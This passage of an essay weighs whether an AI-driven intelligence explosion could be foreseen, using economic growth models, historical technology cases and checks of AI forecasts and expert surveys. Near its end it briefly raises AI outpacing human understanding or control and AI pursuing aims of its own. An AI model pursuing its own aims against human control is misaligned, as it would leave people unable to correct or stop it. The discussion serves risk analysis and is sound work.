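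Their estimate uses a version of Jones's growth equation, with numbers for the whole economy instead of AI software. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year and technology by about 1.25% a year. At that rate, a century makes technology about 3.5 times as productive. Doing the same in ten years takes a great deal of extra research:

1. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so a tenfold pace requires about 21.5 times as much research effort.
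2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast as before. To hold the pace, effort has to keep growing by 40% a year, which is about 29-fold over the decade.
3. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

Research effort would therefore have to grow roughly 600-fold in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much more. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop appears, but AI research effort still grows fivefold every year after it matches the human total. Over a decade, that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

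This calculation counts thinking as the only input to research, but research also needs equipment, experiments and people to carry them out. If these made up 30% of the input and did not grow, making research ten times faster would take about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for such problems, which is still far below the increase they expect from AI.

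They are less sure in a footnote, where they try an equation in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. In that equation, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort speeds up technological progress only about 13 times. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. So whether AI produces a century of progress in a decade depends at least as much on the form of the equation as on the amount of AI, and nobody has data on research effort near these levels.

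MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that physical work would matter less than one might think. AI could do so much thinking that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments. It could also mine old data and replace some experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did in one year what would have taken laboratories 80 years. But they note that a protein's shape is only part of what a drug designer needs to know.

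### From laboratories to factories

Better technology could also speed up production. Today a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If robots could do that work, factories could build more factories, a process MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion.

They illustrate it with a robot that costs $100,000 and does a job that pays $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock, they value its labour at five times the salary, or $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, the robot pays for itself in under six months, and its owner can buy another. The weak point is the assumption that the robot can do the job. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

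Factories take longer to build than robots, with a power station or high-tech factory taking one to three years. If an automated factory could copy itself in two years, and three quarters of factories were always busy doing so, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. That would be far faster than any economy has grown, but far slower than software might improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually peak at a much faster rate, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. Fruit flies show that rapid copying is physically possible, but engineers may not achieve it.

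### Sectors that feed each other

*When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one part of the economy helps the others. Better chips help researchers write better AI software, which in turn helps design chips. For example, Google has reportedly used its AlphaChip system in designing every generation of its AI chips since 2020. Progress also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more chips, which leads to further progress.

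Human workers are not part of the money loop, since higher output no longer leads to more people. Each task that AI takes over strengthens the feedback, because the work moves from workers, whose number grows slowly, to machines, whose number can grow with the economy.

The model has four sectors: the production of goods, software research, chip research and all other research. Let f be the share of the tasks people now do in a sector that AI takes over. With historical estimates filled in, growth becomes explosive if

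f(goods) + 1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(other research) > 1

The multipliers for software and chips are their returns ratios. The ratio for other research is 0.32, and dividing it by labour's 60% share of income gives 0.53. If AI takes over the same share f everywhere, the left side is 7.53 × f, so the threshold for f is about 13%. The economy's long-run growth rate would already double at an f of 8%.

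Chip research accounts for two thirds of that total. If its returns ratio were 1, like software's, the threshold would rise to about 28%. Davidson, Halperin and co-authors acknowledge that transistors may be close to their physical limits, which would make the historical figure of 5 too high. Their figure for software comes from chess programs and computer vision, not from leading AI companies.

"Explosive" here means that output would become infinite in finite time. The four economists don't expect this literally, and interpret crossing the threshold as the start of a temporary period of accelerating growth. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article about the model, they write that an economy just past the threshold might still take many decades to reach infinite output. But one rough calculation, with AI doing all software research and a little of everything else, gives six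 years.

The low threshold depends on an assumption that economists call Cobb-Douglas. Under it, if AI does 13% of the tasks, every tenfold increase in the amount of that work raises total output by about 35%, without limit, even if the amount of other work stays the same. The four economists acknowledge that they have set aside bottlenecks, where a shortage of one input limits output. Their example is a shoemaker with infinitely many left shoes, who can still sell only as many pairs as there are right shoes.

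### Weak links

Like the ten-week research project that AI could speed up at most 10 times, any project is limited by the steps that have to happen in order and that nobody can hurry. If these make up 1% of the work instead of 10%, the limit is 100 times. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
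|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup. No AI could achieve it in a field where more than a tenth of the work has to happen in order at its present speed. The table also shows that automating the last few tasks raises the limit most. Increasing AI's share of the work from 50% to 90% raises the limit from 2 to 10, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100. A forecaster unsure whether AI would take over 95% or 99% of a field would not know whether to expect a speedup of up to 20-fold or up to 100-fold.

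Economists call the slow steps weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else worked. According to a summary by Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that such bottlenecks could hold back growth from AI. They also found that growth could explode if AI completely took over the production of both goods and ideas.

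Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much weak links matter. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas economy. They set it at 0.3, so a shortage of one task is hard to make up with more of another. If AI did some tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

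(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely on a computer might make up a third, and doing it infinitely well would raise output by about 18%. If σ were 0.75 instead, the same change would more than triple output, and if σ were 1, it would make output infinite. The choice of σ alone can therefore explain the whole disagreement with the 13% threshold.

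These calculations hold the list of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas let machines take over more tasks, including research, which produces more ideas. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this extreme case takes decades because people keep doing some essential tasks for that long.

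### Which assumption fits the record

Past automation gives some evidence about σ. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of income that goes to the owners of machines rose from 35% to 42%. In the simplest Cobb-Douglas economy, where every task has the same weight, it would have risen to 81%. The smaller rise fits an economy with weak links much better, because in such an economy work that machines make abundant becomes cheap and earns a smaller part of total income.

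The evidence is tentative. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list a sector's essential tasks and judge to what extent machines did each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic" and their draft preliminary. Past automation may also be a poor guide to AI, which might learn to do the remaining human tasks, as earlier machines could not.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that the economy is nearing a point beyond which improvements in computing make growth rise sharply, and concludes that it is not near. Whether it is near depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs. A forum post on the published version, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists some of his tests. If it were near, productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing, and the share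 of income going to capital should approach 100%. In the first version, four of his six predictions had the wrong sign, according to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*.

Nordhaus's data predate today's AI systems, so they cannot show what those systems will do. The test based on capital's share of income may also miss an explosion, because in the main version of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth explodes while that share stays steady at about 37%.

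Sceptics can fairly reply that computing has improved enormously before without an explosion. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) criticises Jones's fastest scenario, which the blogger gives as 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because AI would take over the remaining tasks sooner. Nobody knows how soon AI will do so, and the record of past machines isn't enough to tell. The evidence therefore supports premise 2 better for particular fields, where few steps are hard to automate, than for the economy as a whole.

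### An explosion that grows like a city

The economic models mostly represent AI as a growing stock of workers. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect something more like a society, in which billions of people work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, with "intelligence growing like a city". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as larger groups of primates, language, writing and bureaucracy. They think the idea of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

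Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They report that these models carry on something like a debate between different points of view, and that encouraging the debate makes the answers more accurate. This is evidence about how models solve hard problems, but it does not show how quickly AI would spread, and the paper contains no growth model or forecast. When Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion is already here, they mean that people and AI already think together in new ways, not that years of AI progress now take months.

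Their picture gives people a larger part than a model in which machines do everything, and they say humans remain in the loop. But they present this mostly as a goal, to be reached by building institutions in which people and AI systems check each other. Human involvement also would not make the outcome easy to foresee. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy.

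### What bottlenecks do to foresight

Bottlenecks make it easier to predict which fields would speed up most. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speedups in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect particle physics and drug development to lag because their experiments are slow or expensive. Estimating how much of each field's work happens outside a computer would produce a similar list.

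Some steps also take a minimum amount of time. A chip factory started today will not produce chips next month. Regulators have fixed schedules too. The American drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine against COVID-19 came almost a month after the trial results.

Some of these minimum times depend on decisions that people can change. A government could waive building permits, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country that did so might soon have most of the world's industry. Advances can also build up unnoticed behind a bottleneck. If AI designs ten times as many drugs while the number of trials stays the same, most of the designs wait, and a change in the rules or a better method of testing could release years' worth of designs at once.

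A slow start also doesn't reveal how growth will behave later. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth eventually explodes if machines come to do every task, falls to a very low rate if they never do 3% of tasks, and keeps rising slowly if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Yet the three paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years", so someone living through those years could predict the next year's growth very well without knowing which path the economy was on.

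People would be one of the slow parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to a century in which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would face the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think about them. They think most of the resulting challenges might be "unknown unknowns", developments that nobody has yet imagined. They expect new concepts to be even harder to predict than new devices. For example, someone in 1925 who knew that physics would advance fastest would still not have known to prepare for nuclear deterrence. But they do not conclude that the result would be a disaster, because the last century was chaotic and still left the world richer and freer.

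Weak links may also slow the benefits of AI more than the dangers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that improving one link does little for a chain, but breaking one can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help somebody attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An intelligence explosion could therefore do serious harm long before it showed up in the growth figures.

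## What past technological revolutions suggest

We can use history to check premises 3 and 4 if we ask separately how well people foresaw great technological changes and whether the changes they failed to foresee harmed them. These questions need separate answers because some changes that almost nobody predicted made people richer and healthier, and people foresaw some changes that turned out to be terrible.

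### The long record of growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, compiles estimates of the world's population over a million years. These put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. The growth rate also rose. The population would have taken about 15,000 years to double at the rate of 10,000 BC, but 34 years at the rate of the 1960s.

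Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who then invented more. The population's growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

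Under that rule, the population would become infinite on a particular date, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in 1960 to be Friday, 13 November 2026. But growth slowed after the 1960s, largely because people had fewer children as they became richer.

The economist Robin Hanson divides the record into separate periods, or growth modes, each with its own steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits three of them to estimates of world output:

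| Mode | Output doubles every | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 160 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 240 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 150 times |

The growth mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The doubling time given for industry is the one the economy was approaching. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years because, in Hanson's model, the change from farming was still under way. If another mode brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.

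A farmer in 1700 who somehow knew Hanson's figures for the past would know of two speedups. Applying them to farming, she would expect the next mode to double output every four to six years, close to the fitted 6.3. But if she expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting had, she would put the change at around AD 3200, more than a thousand years too late. She would also have no idea that the new mode would involve railways, trade unions and atomic bombs. Even this overstates what she could have predicted, because the figures for farming come from a curve fitted to data that includes the industrial age.

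Hanson ran a similar test himself, using only data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the next century, but it grew 37-fold. The model got the eventual doubling time almost exactly right but put the transition forty years too late. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of speed.

A new growth mode might also begin with little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its usual value in one year and by 6% of that value in the next, for example from 4% to about 4.2%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

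### How good the old data are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the idea that growth accelerated steadily over thousands of years. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

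Several datasets that seem to confirm each other share sources. Hanson relied mainly on Brad De Long's output estimates. De Long used Kremer's population figures, which came largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 also draw heavily on the atlas.

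One commenter on Garfinkel's post agreed that the early figures were too noisy to use, and that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration between ancient and medieval times. But he thought the reliable data, from after 1500, showed continuous acceleration. He added that a model with three separate modes has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

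The economist David Roodman, who had modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that the growth rate need not be proportional to size for growth to reach infinity. In the growth equation for AI software, any exponent m above 1 is enough, and his estimate for world output since 10,000 BC corresponds to about 1.55. However, the economy of 1820 was unexpectedly large under his model, and he accepted that growth might have accelerated in jumps. He noted that if Hanson's revolutions kept getting faster, they too would lead to a singularity.

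All of these writers accept that growth became much faster around the Industrial Revolution. Someone who had ruled out such a change because growth had always been slow would have been wrong, and the same reasoning is unsafe today. We cannot tell from the historical record whether or when another such change will come.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used much more energy than it produced.

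The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he saw a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more, those two could cause four, and so on. After eighty doublings, the reaction would have split about as many atoms as a pound of uranium contains.

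Szilard applied for patents in 1934 and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who were not looking for a chain reaction, found that neutrons split uranium. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

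Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another. H. G. Wells had already described atomic bombs destroying cities in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read. So a few people foresaw the outcome, but others had little reason to believe them over Rutherford.

People also predicted harms from atomic weapons that did not happen. In 1960 the novelist and former scientific civil servant C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness. No country has used one in war since 1945.

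### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942, while planning the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and whether the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, a year after the first explosions.

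They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured the rate of fusion at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate about as high as it could plausibly be. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least about 1.6. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

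On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke it up and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and the boat's radio operator died that September.

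Bravo's designers made a best estimate and left out a reaction that mattered. The 1946 report instead used the most unfavourable possible values for the unknown numbers to work out the worst case. This method can rule out a disaster without an exact prediction, but it covers only processes somebody has thought of, and Bravo shows that experts can miss one. For AI, nobody has found a limit as tight as the one on burning air.

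### The Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks.

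About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The American government issued rules based on these ideas in 1976.

The epidemics feared from genetically altered bacteria did not happen, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by such bacteria. The fears may have been mistaken, or the precautions may have worked, but two pieces of evidence favour the first explanation. When researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. The government then relaxed its rules, and no epidemic followed.

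The scientists in 1974 did not know how dangerous the research was, and most of the danger they feared turned out not to exist. Their caution still did fairly little harm, since it delayed the research by months and they could loosen the rules as they learned more. They also left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was starting to use the same techniques in a secret weapons programme. That programme was dangerous even without a laboratory accident.

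### Who gained and who lost

Industrialisation eventually made almost everyone in Britain richer, but the first generations of workers gained little. The economist Robert Allen called this early period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In a 2009 paper, Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%.

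A child who started work in 1780 would therefore have been old before wages caught up. Allen argues that industry needed a great deal of new capital, so profits took a growing share of income until enough had accumulated. Other economic historians, including Gregory Clark, think wages rose earlier. Some people foresaw part of the problem, but this did not prevent the pause. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefited everybody and argued that it could injure workers.

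Peoples who met a society with stronger technology suffered the worst losses. Kremer found that among societies cut off from each other, those with larger populations at the start developed technology faster. Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia about 10,000 years ago, had one of the smallest populations. British settlers arrived in 1803 and took the land for sheep and farms. By 1835 violence and disease had reduced several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians to a few hundred, and the colonists moved most of the survivors to a small island. Their descendants live in Tasmania today.

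The Spanish landed in Mexico in 1519 and took the Aztec capital two years later, with the help of local allies and of smallpox, which neither side understood. By many estimates, the population of central Mexico fell by more than 80% within a century. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, but Japan imported foreign technology, industrialised within a few decades and remained independent.

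The Tasmanians, the Japanese and the peoples of Mexico could not have predicted what contact with foreign powers would bring, so unpredictability cannot explain why their fates differed. The settlers in Tasmania wanted the same land as the Tasmanians, who had no time to acquire the settlers' weapons. Japan had a strong government and some years to respond, and the powers it faced mainly wanted trade. Much of the harm in Mexico came from disease, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. But Tasmania supports the argument that competition for resources can be dangerous even without hostility, because the settlers did not need to hate the Tasmanians to destroy their way of life.

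### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a problem that recurs in many of these cases. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

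The gases known as CFCs are an example of a technology whose dangers were discovered decades after its introduction. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. By then factories were producing hundreds of thousands of tons a year. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

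Acting early can also be a mistake. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) points out that the government later dropped these restrictions and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

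Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply once they found out what was wrong, since he did not expect forecasting to solve the problem. An intelligence explosion would make this harder. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and a treaty. If a technology spread worldwide in three years and diplomats worked no faster than they did then, the spread would be complete long before they agreed on a treaty.

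### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will follow the pattern of electricity and computers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. They argue that sudden progress in methods would not cause sudden change in the economy, because product development and adoption have their own speed limits.

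"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as its main historical example of slow adoption. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently, all by trial and error. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

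Narayanan and Kapoor write that it would have been "futile" to try to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and that we will be better able to plan for what lies beyond advanced AI once it has arrived. In effect, they accept premise 3 over the long run but reject premise 4, because they think people will have time to adapt.

This argument covers harm from ordinary economic use, but *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It predicts that defences will keep up if governments invest in them, as defences against computer viruses eventually did after a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

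The most serious objection is that no earlier technology, such as the electric motor, did the research to improve itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project) calls this the biggest disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect that reliance to increase gradually, without a single turning point.

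Kremer's model of historical growth gives the objection some support. In it, growth accelerated because more technology led to more inventors, and stopped accelerating when richer people had fewer children. AI systems that could invent would restore the link between technology and the number of inventors, because a richer economy could build more of them. This makes AI resemble the growth of the human population more than the spread of electricity. But restoring the link would not remove the delays in using inventions, which Kremer's model leaves out.

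The disagreement is partly about which past events AI resembles. General-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and the internet brought slow change that was mostly beneficial in the end. When peoples of very unequal power met, the change was often fast and disastrous for the weaker side. The second comparison fits only if AI systems come to pursue aims of their own, and we cannot learn from history whether they will.

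### What survivors cannot record

People can only look back on technologies that humanity survived, however dangerous those technologies were. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If they had overlooked a reaction, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did, and the atmosphere had burned, no historian would have been left to record the failed prediction.

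Suppose new technologies are equally likely to carry a 0.1% or a 10% chance of extinction per century. Humanity's chance of surviving five centuries would be 99.5% in the first case and 59% in the second. Survivors would see the same record of survival in either case. Some philosophers think survival is still evidence, because it is more likely if the risk is low. Even if they are right, surviving five centuries would raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50% to about 63%.

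This means that our survival tells us little about the risk of extinction, not that the risk is high. The evidence has to come from disasters that left witnesses and from near misses. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

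## What forecasts and expert surveys show

In the last few years, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress that include numbers and dates, and some can now be checked. Their accuracy matters for premise 3, because people who misjudge next year's AI are unlikely to do better with an event that has never happened. AI researchers have also said in surveys and interviews what they expect from an intelligence explosion, although nobody can check those expectations yet.

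### A tournament and a gold medal

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, held a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts in a relevant subject, such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. The institute gave them incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

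By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. On four questions about AI, systems did much better than either group had expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI reached, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
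| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count the forecasts as one large mistake than as four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts a chance of about 1 in 500.

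Forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

The institute compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The trend rule is of little use for predicting an intelligence explosion, which would break the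 trend.

The institute found no correlation between how accurate participants were on the short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction, so the short-term results don't help decide whose views on the risk to trust.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%.

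This looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant five of them. The four best earlier systems had each solved only one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts did underestimate AI, but only by about three problems.

The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizon. The version in the survey measures how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that an AI system completes with 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. METR's data since 2024 suggested that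 the time horizon was doubling about every four months, which would have taken the record to around 6 hours by December, so the experts had apparently expected the trend to slow.

### The moving date of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake, at least at first. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author.

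*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. The other authors had later medians, and the post suggests reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. According to Longterm Wiki, several newspapers later compared the scenario's most likely year with the project's new median, which made the change in its forecast look larger than it was.

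The project later pushed back its forecast, however. When it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that the measurable ones were coming true at about two thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone due two years after publication would take three. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quoted Kokotajlo as writing, "Things seem to be going somewhat slower." During 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, also moved their median date for general AI further into the future.

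Forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly in mid-2026, then published a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. The main reason for the update was METR's study of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were only catching up with evidence that the companies had made public months before.

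Within twenty months, one careful group moved its forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s and back. Good and Vinge both expected superhuman machines within about thirty years, which was too early, while the tournament's forecasters were too late. Forecasts of steady trends have done better, which fits the models of the feedback loop, in which a small change in the exponent can move a date by years. These results are good evidence that the timing of an intelligence explosion would be unpredictable. They are weak evidence about the outcome, because almost all of the questions were about test scores and dates.

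### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about an intelligence explosion for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

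Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, interviewees said automation would worsen other risks by speeding everything up. In 17, they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as shortages of computing power or data.

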